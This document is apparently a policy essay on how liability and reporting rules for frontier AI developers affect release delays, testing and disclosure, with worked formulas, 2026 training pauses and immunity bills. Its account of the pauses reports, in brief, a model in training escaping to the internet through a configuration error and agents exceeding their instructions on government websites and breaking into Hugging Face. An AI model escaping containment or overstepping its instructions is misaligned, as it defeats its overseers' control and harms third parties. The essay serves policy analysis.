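The developer should cancel the release if the profit from it wouldn't cover the cost of waiting and the liability that remains afterwards. At the best release date, the remaining expected liability is always D/k, or $200 million in the example. If V is the profit from releasing the model immediately, the developer goes ahead only when

V > D·t + D/k

If the best delay is zero, the condition is simply that V exceeds s·p·H.

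In the $500 billion case with full liability, the right-hand side is $844 million. Suppose the model would earn $100 million a month for eight months before a better one replaced it, so V is $800 million. After waiting 6.4 months, the developer would have about $156 million of profit left to earn and an expected liability of $200 million, so it would never release the model. If the model could earn that much for twelve months instead of eight, the developer would wait 6.4 months and then release it.

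Weil calls the fear that liability will chill innovation "overstated", because if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, it will attract investment even if developers have to pay for its risks. This argument holds for very profitable models. In the $500 billion case, a developer would delay a model worth $5 billion but wouldn't cancel it. Liability is most likely to stop the development of models that could cause a disaster and would earn only modest profits.

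The formula measures only how long customers wait, since the developer can go on using an unreleased model for research.

### Rivals and uncertain rulings

A company that waits may also lose customers to a competitor. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its 2026 training pause put it at a disadvantage and that it doesn't know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that each company can slow only its own work.

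A liability law that applies to every developer reduces this cost. Suppose a developer loses $100 million for each month it waits, $60 million of it from customers who switch to rivals. If those rivals faced the same liability and waited as long, the developer would lose only $40 million a month. Its best delay in the $50 billion example would then rise from 1.8 months to 3.7. The threat of a lawsuit against one company should therefore cause less delay than a rule that affects the whole industry.

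Uncertainty about the law can also lengthen the delay, but only if a court will soon resolve it. Suppose the developer in the $50 billion example thinks courts are equally likely to make it pay for everything or for nothing. If it treats its share as 50%, it will wait about two weeks before release, at an average cost of $245 million. But if it expects a decisive ruling in one month, waiting for the ruling lowers that cost slightly, to $242 million, because it can then release the model immediately if it owes nothing or continue testing if it owes everything. If the ruling were two months away, waiting for it would cost more than it saved. Appeals often take years, so a developer would rarely hold back a model until one ended.

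### A model of self-driving cars

*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) presents a more detailed model of how liability affects the launch of self-driving cars. In the model, a single company decides how much to invest in safety, when to launch the car and what to charge, while ordinary cars remain on sale. If a self-driving car crashes, the company pays a fixed share of the damage, however careful it was. Most of the numbers come from the American car market, including 7.4 accident claims a year for every 100 insured cars and about $39,000 of damage per car in an accident.

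In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model of a company developing a self-driving car, giving the company a larger share of the liability for crashes made it launch the car later and sell fewer of them. The company also invested less in safety during the early years, though more later on. For the first eight years, the technology was safest when the company had no liability, and the strictest liability produced the safest cars only after 20 years.

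Early investment fell because a safer design reduces the company's liability costs only for the cars it sells, and in the first few years it sells few or none. Stricter liability also reduces the sales and profit margins the company can expect, which makes the project less attractive. Once the company sells many cars, a small reduction in the accident rate saves it a lot of money, so it invests more than it would have without liability.

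This weakens the release formula's assumption that k stays the same however much the developer has to pay. If stricter liability leads a company to spend less on early safety work, k will fall, and customers may wait longer for a model that is no safer.

The company never develops the car if its share of liability exceeds 29%. Dawid and Muehlheusser deliberately chose a cost of safety research that would produce such a threshold, so the figure isn't a forecast. If the research were cheap enough, the company would develop the car even if it had to pay for every crash, and if the research were expensive enough, it wouldn't develop the car under any rule.

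In the model, the best policy for self-driving cars is to place no extra liability on their makers. The company still invests in safety, because buyers suffer part of the harm from crashes and will pay less for a dangerous car. That incentive is much weaker in the hospital case, because the patient isn't a customer. The model also doesn't include accidents large enough to bankrupt the company. Its finding about early delays therefore applies better to AI products that mainly put their users at risk than to catastrophes.

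Under a negligence rule, the company in the model pays for all the damage until its cars reach a set level of safety, and then pays nothing. It therefore has a strong reason to reach that level quickly. A stricter standard increases early investment in safety but still postpones the launch. The technology becomes safe sooner than under strict liability, but negligence doesn't improve safety in the long run, because the company has no legal reason to go beyond the standard.

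The best standard in the model allows about 8.5 accidents a year per 100 self-driving cars, slightly more than ordinary cars have. Some buyers value self-driving enough that the benefit to them outweighs a few extra crashes. The equivalent for AI developers would be a court that accepts an AI system as reasonably safe even though it could be made safer.

Dawid and Muehlheusser also examined a government rule that forbids sales until the cars reach a minimum level of safety. Its effects were almost the same as those of negligence liability. They didn't study a duty to disclose information, so their results don't show how liability compares with a reporting requirement like California's.

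### Audits and fines for AI companies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI developer that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. They bear the cost of any accidents, so they will pay more for a safer model.

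Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may spend too little, because its safety work helps every agency but its fees recover only part of the benefit. An audit with large fines can correct this by forcing the developer to meet a minimum level of safety. A moderate minimum can raise the industry's total profit, but if the minimum is too strict, profits fall, and the businesses may adopt AI more slowly or the developer may leave the market.

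Fines for accidents work much like liability, because companies pay only when something goes wrong. Raising them also makes companies spend more on safety and earn less from AI, which again might slow adoption. In Tsoy's model, then, audits don't necessarily allow faster adoption than payments for harm, and how strict a rule is matters more than which kind it is.

An "audit" in this model enforces a minimum standard. A law that only required the developer to publish its safety spending would not have this effect. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, where liability should cause the longest delays according to the release formula. The model doesn't represent calendar time, so it can show that a rule discourages adoption but not how many months of delay the rule would cause.

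### When developers have little reason to wait

Liability causes delay only if developers believe they will probably have to pay. Because so many victims never sue or can't prove causation, a developer could reasonably expect to pay for less than the 40% needed to cause any delay in the $50 billion example. Medical device companies applied to sell about 40% fewer new types of device during mass litigation, but by then thousands of people had sued them. AI developers that face only the possibility of a suit have less reason to delay.

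A very successful developer may also find it too expensive to wait. If a new model would earn $1 billion a month, a fully liable developer with the same 1% risk would delay it only if the possible harm were more than $200 billion. A developer earning $100 million a month would delay if the harm were more than $20 billion. Having more assets makes a developer more cautious, because a rich company can lose more in court. OpenAI and Google might therefore ignore the risk of a $20 billion accident that would make a smaller company wait, but take a $500 billion accident more seriously than a company that would go bankrupt after paying a small part of the damages.

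A developer that underestimates the risk will release models too soon. After a first serious accident, developers might instead overestimate the risk and delay models that are reasonably safe.

### Whether clear liability would speed up adoption

Making developers pay for their models' mistakes may not lead businesses to adopt AI faster, because developers would raise their prices to cover the claims. Suppose a hospital expects a diagnostic model to cause $3 million of harm a year, and the hospital would have to compensate the patients. If a new law makes the developer pay instead, the hospital expects to save $3 million a year, but the developer needs to charge $3 million a year more, so the hospital has no more reason to buy the model than before.

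Dawid and Muehlheusser show that this cancelling-out happens whenever buyers take full account of the harm they would otherwise have to pay for. In their main model, buyers don't, because insurance or a lack of money protects them from part of the cost. Moving liability to the company then raises the price by more than buyers think the protection is worth, and sales fall.

Shifting liability to the developer would increase adoption if buyers overestimated the risk. If the hospital expected $5 million of harm a year and the developer correctly expected $3 million, the developer could charge an extra $4 million a year to take on the liability, and both would expect to be better off. Clear rules would also increase adoption where nobody knows who is liable. Without them, the hospital and the developer might both insure against the same $3 million of claims, and the hospital would in effect pay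 for both policies.

Many business leaders say that fear of AI's mistakes has slowed their use of it, but this doesn't show how many would adopt it faster if developers were liable. Liability is most likely to speed adoption if the rule clearly divides responsibility between developers and the businesses that use their models. Strict liability for developers would do this, as would a negligence rule with well-understood standards.

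### Reporting rules that can stop a model

A report causes little delay unless the developer needs someone's permission to carry on after publishing it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish who has the power to stop a model, and they note that this wouldn't require anyone to slow down. They also observe that outsiders at most laboratories can currently ask questions and issue warnings but can't stop anything.

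OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) recommends making paperwork this kind of barrier. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI wants developers to have safety documents ready before they continue a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. If the documents take three weeks to prepare and training can't continue without them, they delay research by three weeks.

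Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to have similar powers. In June 2026, he called for mandatory testing and government authority to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. He went further in an essay on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would require risk assessments whenever a company started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block its training, internal use or release. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and an agency could extend that period.

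The waiting period would slow research directly, which ordinary liability rarely does. It would also be longer than many of the delays that liability might cause. In the release example, a fully liable developer would wait three months only if the possible harm were about $90 billion. The waiting period would apply even if the developer expected never to pay for harm. It wouldn't necessarily delay sales, because the developer could sell the model while waiting to use it for research.

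Tests and assessments may cause less delay than their supporters hope if companies can satisfy them easily. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that a determined company could manipulate any risk report a law might specify. He claims that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it takes seriously. An approval power avoids part of this problem, because officials can refuse a weak report. But it also adds its own delay, because officials may need months to decide, or may refuse a safe model to avoid blame.

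Whether liability slows development more than reporting therefore depends on what the reporting rule requires and how much of the harm developers expect to pay for. A duty to publish a summary almost certainly slows development less than full liability for a large possible harm. But a duty to pass an audit, wait 90 days or obtain permission could easily slow it more than liability in the American courts, where developers expect to pay for only part of the harm.

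### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down for safety reasons in 2026, which gives some idea of how long such delays can last.

| | What slowed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos model | Release | About four months, from February to June |
| OpenAI's August pause | Some training | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
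| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | No public end date |
| Anthropic's next base model | The start of training | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources from training to safety.

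The September pause followed another escape, in which a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI used teams of agents to look for other ways out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* instead links the pause to agents that had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, and reports that OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops.

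Neither tool clearly caused these pauses. No one had yet sued OpenAI over its agents when either pause began, and California's emergency office had decided that the law didn't require a report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI may have feared future lawsuits, especially after 15 states demanded answers on 3 August. But the damage to Hugging Face was probably far too small for expected compensation alone to justify OpenAI stopping the training of its best models. Concern about a worse accident, damage to its reputation and pressure from politicians are more plausible reasons.

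SB 53 could have influenced the decision to pause because it requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI had adopted its framework before the law existed and used it to classify Astra's hacking ability. Once the law made the framework binding, ignoring a "Critical" result would have carried a legal risk as well as a practical one. But the maximum fine of $1 million is tiny compared with the cost of a two-week pause, so the law's effect was probably minor.

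OpenAI's own rules are now the clearest source of delay. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety cases and stricter demands for evidence "slow the pace of model releases". According to the paper, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. These rules are more like a strict audit than a report, except that OpenAI sets the standard and judges its own compliance.

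Amodei said that no safety incident had caused Anthropic's delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company wanted better alignment (making sure the model behaves as its developers intend) and stronger security before it trained the next generation. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety-related teams and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admitted that they would make up for some of the lost time. A six-week delay in starting the main training run may therefore slow the company's overall research by less than six weeks.

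Anthropic has delayed a model before without being legally required to. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that it delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. Claude came out in 2023, before the first prominent injury suit against a chatbot company and before California had a reporting law for frontier developers. The delay was about as long as the one in the $500 billion example, where the developer expects to pay for all the harm.

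The commercial cost of waiting is uncertain. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that holding back Mythos had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Yet Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day it announced the training delay. An index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay. If waiting six weeks cost the company little, D in the release formula would be low, and even moderate liability could be enough to make it wait.

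Tech Trenches is sceptical of the announcement because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic also released new versions of its models on 9 November, so its customers may not have noticed any slowdown. The best outside evidence for the delay comes from financial reporting. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had postponed training a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft. The filing made the claim more believable because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, but it didn't cause the delay.

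## How the two tools act on each other

Liability can make a disclosure more reliable, as it does with Anthropic's prospectus. But fear of lawsuits can also lead a developer to test less and write less down. Reports, in turn, help injured people find out whom to sue and what to allege. A law that changes either liability or reporting will therefore often change the effect of the other.

### How reports lead to lawsuits

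Makers of medical devices must report deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which normally puts the reports in a public database. In the 1990s, thousands of reports arrived each month and only about 15 employees were reviewing them, so the FDA let the makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries instead. It kept the summaries from the public for almost 20 years, mainly because their format didn't fit the public database. Between 1999 and 2019, 5.8 million reports went into the hidden database and 8.2 million into the public one. The FDA released the hidden reports only after Kaiser Health News revealed the programme in March 2019, and it ended the programme that June.

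Galasso and Luo, who found fewer new devices during mass litigation, used the hidden database to test whether publication leads to lawsuits. Companies were more likely to face mass litigation over a type of device if the public database held more reports about it. Extra reports in the hidden database made no difference. The result was the same when they excluded the first 12 types of device in the programme, whose problems lawyers might already have known about.

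Secrecy may not explain the whole difference. The FDA didn't allow companies to put deaths and some serious injuries in the hidden database, so the hidden reports probably described milder problems that fewer people would have sued over anyway. But lawyers do search the public database for possible cases and clients. A report can therefore lead to a lawsuit even though, as Galasso and Luo note, federal law generally bars using mandatory reports as evidence in civil suits.

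The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in also followed a disclosure. LASST filed it ten weeks after OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

This link means that a reporting law can delay a model by much longer than the paperwork takes. In the earlier release example with $50 billion of possible harm, a developer that expects to pay for 20% of the harm releases its model immediately. Suppose a new law makes developers publish their test results and accidents, and victims can then prove enough of their claims to raise the share paid to 60%. The formula for the best delay now gives

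t = ln(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.01 × $50 billion / $100 million) / 0.5 = 0.8 months

The developer waits about 25 days, and its work in that time cuts the chance of harm from 1% to 0.67%. Finishing the report takes another three days. If victims couldn't sue, the law would delay the model by only those three days, so 25 of the 28 days depend on liability. Anyone comparing release dates before and after the law would attribute all 28 to reporting.

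California's SB 53 probably has a smaller effect because it keeps incident reports confidential. In the hospital case, the patient's lawyers could use the published summary of the developer's risk assessments to argue that the developer should have foreseen the attack. But they couldn't get the state's file on an earlier, similar incident through a public records request.

Lawsuits also reveal information that no reporting law requires. Claimants can demand internal documents, and a trial can make them public, as Elon Musk's suit did with emails and diary entries from OpenAI. But few cases reach trial. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the vast majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, as Garcia's case against Character.AI did.

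### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Liability can discourage a company from investigating a product that is already on sale. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, modelled a company that receives a private hint that its product may be dangerous. The company can pay for research to find out, and it can recall the product. A recall prevents future injuries, but people treat it as a confession, so those already hurt realise the product may have caused their injuries and sue. Ben-Shahar found that companies may therefore recall too few products, and do so too late, and that harsher liability can make this worse.

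Two drug recalls support the assumption that a recall attracts lawsuits. Nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the company recalled it, although the label already carried a warning. Within a year of the recall, Bayer faced almost 15,000 suits. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, a few years after early studies had suggested a risk to the heart, and thousands of people soon sued. Neither case proves that fear of lawsuits delayed the recall.

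An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. A company's medical chatbot has a fault that has already caused $200 million of harm and will cause another $100 million if it stays on sale. Few victims suspect the chatbot, so if the company stays silent, it expects to pay for only 10% of the $300 million total, or $30 million. If it announces the fault and withdraws the chatbot, it prevents the further harm but expects to pay for 80% of the past harm, or $160 million. Staying silent therefore saves it $130 million, and would save it $260 million if courts doubled all damages.

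The company also has no reason to spend $5 million investigating a suspected fault, because it would keep the chatbot on sale whatever the result.

The company has a much stronger incentive to announce the fault if it discovers it early. If the chatbot had caused only $5 million of harm, announcing the fault would cost the company $4 million, while staying silent would cost it $10.5 million. Liability therefore encourages companies to look for faults before much harm has occurred, but can discourage them later. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could cause a lot of harm within weeks.

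An AI developer can often correct an online model without telling anyone, an option Merck didn't have. A silent correction prevents further injuries and attracts no lawsuits, so liability may do less damage to safety in AI than in medicine. But past victims never learn what hurt them, and other developers don't hear about a fault that their own models may share.

Written test results create a legal risk for the developer even before it releases a model. An engineer's memo saying that the model can write working attack code would help the stroke patient prove that the developer foresaw the danger. If the developer released the model anyway, the memo might also support punitive damages for recklessness. The developer could respond by making the model safer, but it could also skip the test or tell engineers not to write down the results.

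A developer can also have its lawyers commission the test. American courts generally protect confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, though not the underlying facts. This makes the results harder for claimants to obtain, but the engineers who need to fix the model may not see them either.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to expand negligence law for AI, but according to the summary of his article in The ALI Adviser, no change in legal doctrine will adequately fix the reluctance to investigate and disclose new risks.

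Nobody seems to have measured how much testing AI developers avoid for this reason. Evidence from the hidden FDA database is mildly reassuring. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that companies rarely used it to conceal serious incidents, and companies with more deaths and injuries didn't file more hidden reports. But the FDA restricted what companies could file there, which limited how much they could have hidden.

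### Ways to encourage candour

Confidential reporting would solve the chatbot company's problem at past victims' expense. If the company could tell an agency about the fault and withdraw the chatbot without alerting past victims, it would expect to pay $20 million, compared with $30 million if it stayed silent. The public would avoid $100 million of further harm. But past victims would receive $140 million less than if the company had announced the fault, and the company would have less reason to test its next product before release.

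California keeps frontier developers' incident reports confidential, and European regulators have refused to publish reports about medical devices. Confidentiality doesn't guarantee that the reports stay out of court. An exemption from public records law stops a journalist from getting a report from the state, but it doesn't necessarily stop a claimant from demanding the developer's own copy.

A ban on using reports as evidence gives a company more protection during a trial, because victims have to prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. That may be impossible if the report is the only good account of what happened. The ban wouldn't help the chatbot company much if the report were public, because lawyers could still use it to find clients.

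Protecting whistleblowers makes it riskier for a developer to stay silent about a danger it knows of, without reducing anyone's compensation. The Illinois frontier law protects them and provides confidential channels for employees to raise concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). However, employees can report only what somebody has discovered, and a developer that fears leaks may share test results with fewer people or run fewer tests.

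Ben-Shahar recommends reducing the liability of companies that act on bad news. The reduction might have to be large. The chatbot company would announce its fault only if it expected to pay for less than 15% of the past harm instead of 80%. Ben-Shahar acknowledges that courts often couldn't verify the facts needed to set the right reduction. A company that expected the reduction would also have less reason to make its chatbot safe in the first place.

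Governments could instead penalize companies for hiding faults. If officials had a 20% chance of discovering that the company had hidden the fault, the penalty would have to exceed $650 million to outweigh the $130 million the company saved by hiding it. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. A law could also require particular tests, so that developers couldn't avoid learning about faults by choosing not to test for them.

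### Published promises as a standard of care

Disclosure can help courts decide how careful a developer should have been, which is hard with so few precedents. If most leading developers publish that they pay outsiders to test their models' hacking ability, a developer that doesn't will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes how voluntary commitments can become best practice in an industry and then the basis of negligence suits. Following common practice isn't a complete defence, though, since a court can decide that a whole industry has been careless.

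Suppose the developer in the hospital case had a safety framework that promised three weeks of outside testing, but released the model after one week. Only the state can enforce SB 53, but the patient could sue for ordinary negligence and use the broken promise as evidence.

The promise might carry extra weight because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. According to Lawfare, courts often treat breaking a law as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence when the law was designed to prevent the kind of harm the defendant caused. The developer would reply that SB 53 is about catastrophes, not an injury to one patient. It could also argue that three weeks of testing was more than reasonable care required. The patient would still have to show that the missing two weeks of testing would probably have prevented the attack.

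Making promises legally risky gives developers a reason to promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the developer had kept them. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median score. The review suggests that low scores may be normal in such a young field, so fear of lawsuits may not be the cause. But now that the frameworks are legally binding, a company's lawyers have more reason to replace "will test" with "may consider testing".

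Following its own safety framework helps a developer in court less than violating it hurts. A jury may accept that a developer followed its framework and still find the framework inadequate. This is especially likely under laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which leave companies to write and check their own frameworks, as Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out. Medical devices that pass the FDA's strictest review are largely exempt from suits over their design, but a government agency has examined those designs.

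### Immunity in return for disclosure or audits

Some policymakers want to give developers more certainty by exchanging liability for other duties. Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 offered very different terms.

| | What the developer does | Legal protection | Main exceptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's certification plan | Meets a private body's safety standards and undergoes yearly audits | Immunity from tort claims when customers misuse its models | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | A policy proposal, not a bill |
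| Federal RISE Act | Publishes technical documents and explains the product's limits to professionals | Immunity for errors when licensed professionals use the product to serve clients | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, or harm caused by a late update | Not enacted |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishes a safety protocol, follows it before release, and publishes a report on the model | Immunity for certain catastrophes | Intentional or reckless harm | Stalled in committee in May 2026 |
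| California SB 813 | May choose to undergo an audit | None, though a court can consider the audit | Not applicable | Signed on 9 September 2026 |

Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards, and each developer could choose which one to join. To stop developers from all picking the most lenient body, the commission could revoke the licence of any body that ignored violations. Every developer that body had certified would then lose its immunity. This threat might not be believable if the body had certified most of the industry.

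The immunity would cover the hospital case, because a customer misused the model. It wouldn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, because Ball would keep developers liable for harm from their own use of models, including harm done by an agent that escapes during testing. He also suggests weaker versions. Immunity could end above a limit such as $500 million of property damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

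Ball later wrote a draft law that doesn't include this exchange. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks but leave ordinary tort law in place. The draft describes tort law as better suited to AI than fixed regulations or licences.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) in the U.S. Congress in June 2025. The bill would require a developer to publish a model card, which describes a product's training data, tests and limits, and a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's behaviour. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing.

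If a doctor relied on a qualifying model and missed a tumour, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. The immunity would cover false or misleading output even if a reasonable developer could have foreseen the harm, unless the developer was reckless. It would override state law, except for claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

The bill does more than most proposals to encourage candour. A developer that discovers a serious new way for its product to fail loses its immunity if it doesn't update its documents within 30 days and someone is hurt as a result. Reporting the fault is therefore safer than hiding it. But the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the fault, and a developer with immunity doesn't reduce the damages it would owe by looking for one.

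*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, a statement from Senator Lummis's office, argues that current liability rules discourage investment in AI for professionals. Her bill could itself slow adoption, because doctors might avoid a model if they alone had to pay for its mistakes. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

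The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would require much less in return for immunity. The safety protocol would need only a "high-level summary" of topics such as testing and cybersecurity, and the developer could black out proprietary information. The developer could skip new documents if it didn't reasonably foresee that a model would be materially different from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's rules or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

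The immunity would begin at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, if the harm involved a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that the model committed without meaningful human involvement. If an agent attacked a power grid on its own, victims could sue the developer for negligence over $900 million of damage, but would have to prove recklessness or intent if the damage reached $1.1 billion. A developer could therefore owe less after a worse disaster, which is the opposite of what Weil's punitive damages are meant to do.

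PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI supported SB 3444 and that critics found the bill unusually permissive. The Senate extended the committee's deadline several times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). That record lists no committee vote up to then. In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, which mandates audits.

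Early versions of California's SB 813 resembled Ball's plan. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. Pillsbury, a law firm, told clients that certification might give developers an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the allegations are true. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* also describes a version that might have protected certified developers from civil liability.

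The signed law has no such protection. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for approving independent auditors. Developers don't have to hire them. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can't have the case dismissed simply because it passed an audit, but it can use a good audit to argue that it was careful. The claimant can argue that the audit missed something important.

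### When giving up liability might be worthwhile

Granting developers immunity in exchange for safety work can reduce risk if they would otherwise expect to pay for little of the harm. In the $50 billion example, a developer that expects to pay for 20% has an expected liability of $100 million and releases the model immediately. If the government offers it full immunity for first spending half a month testing and fixing the model, the developer accepts, because the wait costs it only $50 million. The chance of harm falls from 1% to 0.78%, which prevents about $110 million of expected harm. Society gains from the safety work, although the victims of any accident would receive nothing.

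The same offer of immunity would increase the risk from a developer that expected to pay in full. Without immunity, that developer would wait 1.8 months and cut the chance of harm to 0.4%. It would wait only the required half month if it had immunity, and the model it released would be almost twice as likely to cause harm.

Giving developers protection from liability in exchange for paperwork alone does worse in both cases. A developer might spend $500,000 on documents to remove $100 million of expected liability without making its model any safer. SB 3444 comes close to this, since it requires a developer to follow its own protocol but sets no minimum for what the protocol must achieve.

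Supporters of these exchanges argue that immunity would also make developers more open. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) argues that companies with less fear of lawsuits could, in principle, disclose their practices fully, and others could use that information to prevent harm. Immunity would remove the chatbot company's reason to hide its fault. But reports would no longer lead to the lawsuits that caused most of the delay, and most of the safety work, in the disclosure example. Officials or customers would have to respond to the reports instead.

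Ball adds that lawsuits are an expensive and unpredictable way to set safety standards. Victims receive only about half of what defendants spend on tort cases, compared with about 85% under the federal vaccine compensation programme. He thinks a single bad ruling by a court with no expertise in AI could delay American developers by months. He also points out that people can't sue a phone company when a criminal uses its network for fraud, and argues that AI will be just as basic a technology.

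The comparison with phone companies is weak for the most dangerous uses, because an AI developer can train its model to refuse requests for attack code and can often monitor what customers ask for. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that only the developer could take primary responsibility for. Immunity for misuse would give the developer less reason to improve those safeguards beyond what certification requires, and certification standards may fall behind as models gain new abilities.

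The stroke patient would also get no compensation, since the attacker can't pay. Haykel suggests combining immunity with other policies, such as a fund that pays victims without requiring proof of fault. If developers paid into the fund according to how risky their models were, they would still have a financial reason to make the models safer. But as with insurance, someone would have to measure that risk before the accidents happened.

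## Which tool reduces which risks, and at what price

A delay or a legal bill is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm. In the $50 billion release example, a fully liable developer waits 1.8 months, which costs it about $180 million in lost profit and prevents $300 million of expected harm. The reporting duty in the same example costs only about $10 million, but it prevents harm only if someone acts on the report. It would be worth the money if it led someone to remove a fiftieth of the risk.

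### Four tests for choosing a tool

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, proposed four tests for choosing between liability and safety rules that a government sets in advance:

- Who knows more about the risk? Liability leaves decisions about precautions to the company, so it works best when the company knows more than the government.
- Can the company pay for the harm it might cause? If it can't, the threat of damages is too weak.
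- Will victims sue? A company has little to fear from harm that nobody can trace to it.
- What does each system cost to run? Courts have nothing to do until someone is hurt, whereas officials have to check that companies are following a rule even if no accident ever happens.

Liability works well for risks like cutting down a tree in a garden. Shavell (1983) points out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that no official would know how likely the tree is to hit the neighbour's garage. The tree's owner can probably pay for the garage, and the neighbour knows whom to sue. Safety rules work better for asbestos, because it can cause losses larger than a company's assets, and someone with lung cancer may never learn whether their workplace caused it. Shavell thinks societies roughly follow these criteria when they choose between liability and safety rules, although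 interest groups also influence the choice.

### What reporting adds

Under the safety rules Shavell had in mind, a company can't operate until it takes the required precautions. A reporting law is weaker because it doesn't have to require any precautions. It can still change the answers to two of the tests by getting developers to tell officials about risks only they knew of and by helping victims find out whom to sue. But it doesn't help developers pay for the harm they cause.

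Disclosure alone won't make AI developers careful enough, according to Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of California's expert study. They compare this to climate change, where decades of reasonably clear science haven't given fossil fuel companies enough reason to cut emissions. They see disclosure mainly as preparation for other measures, such as better rules, contracts that divide responsibility, or lawsuits.

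The climate comparison may be too pessimistic, since American factories probably did reduce their pollution once they had to publish figures on it. But unlike those figures, which named each factory, California's summaries of AI incidents won't name the companies, so the public will have much less to react to.

Officials can act on reports that the public never sees. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing regulators could deal with some of the problems that incident reports reveal, without new powers specific to AI. That seems plausible for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but less so for a model that is unusually good at hacking, since no California agency has the power to block its release.

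### Three kinds of harm

The table applies Shavell's tests to an injury to a chatbot user, a criminal's use of a model in a cyberattack, and a catastrophe that costs more than any developer could pay.

| | Injury to a chatbot user | Cyberattack using a model | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
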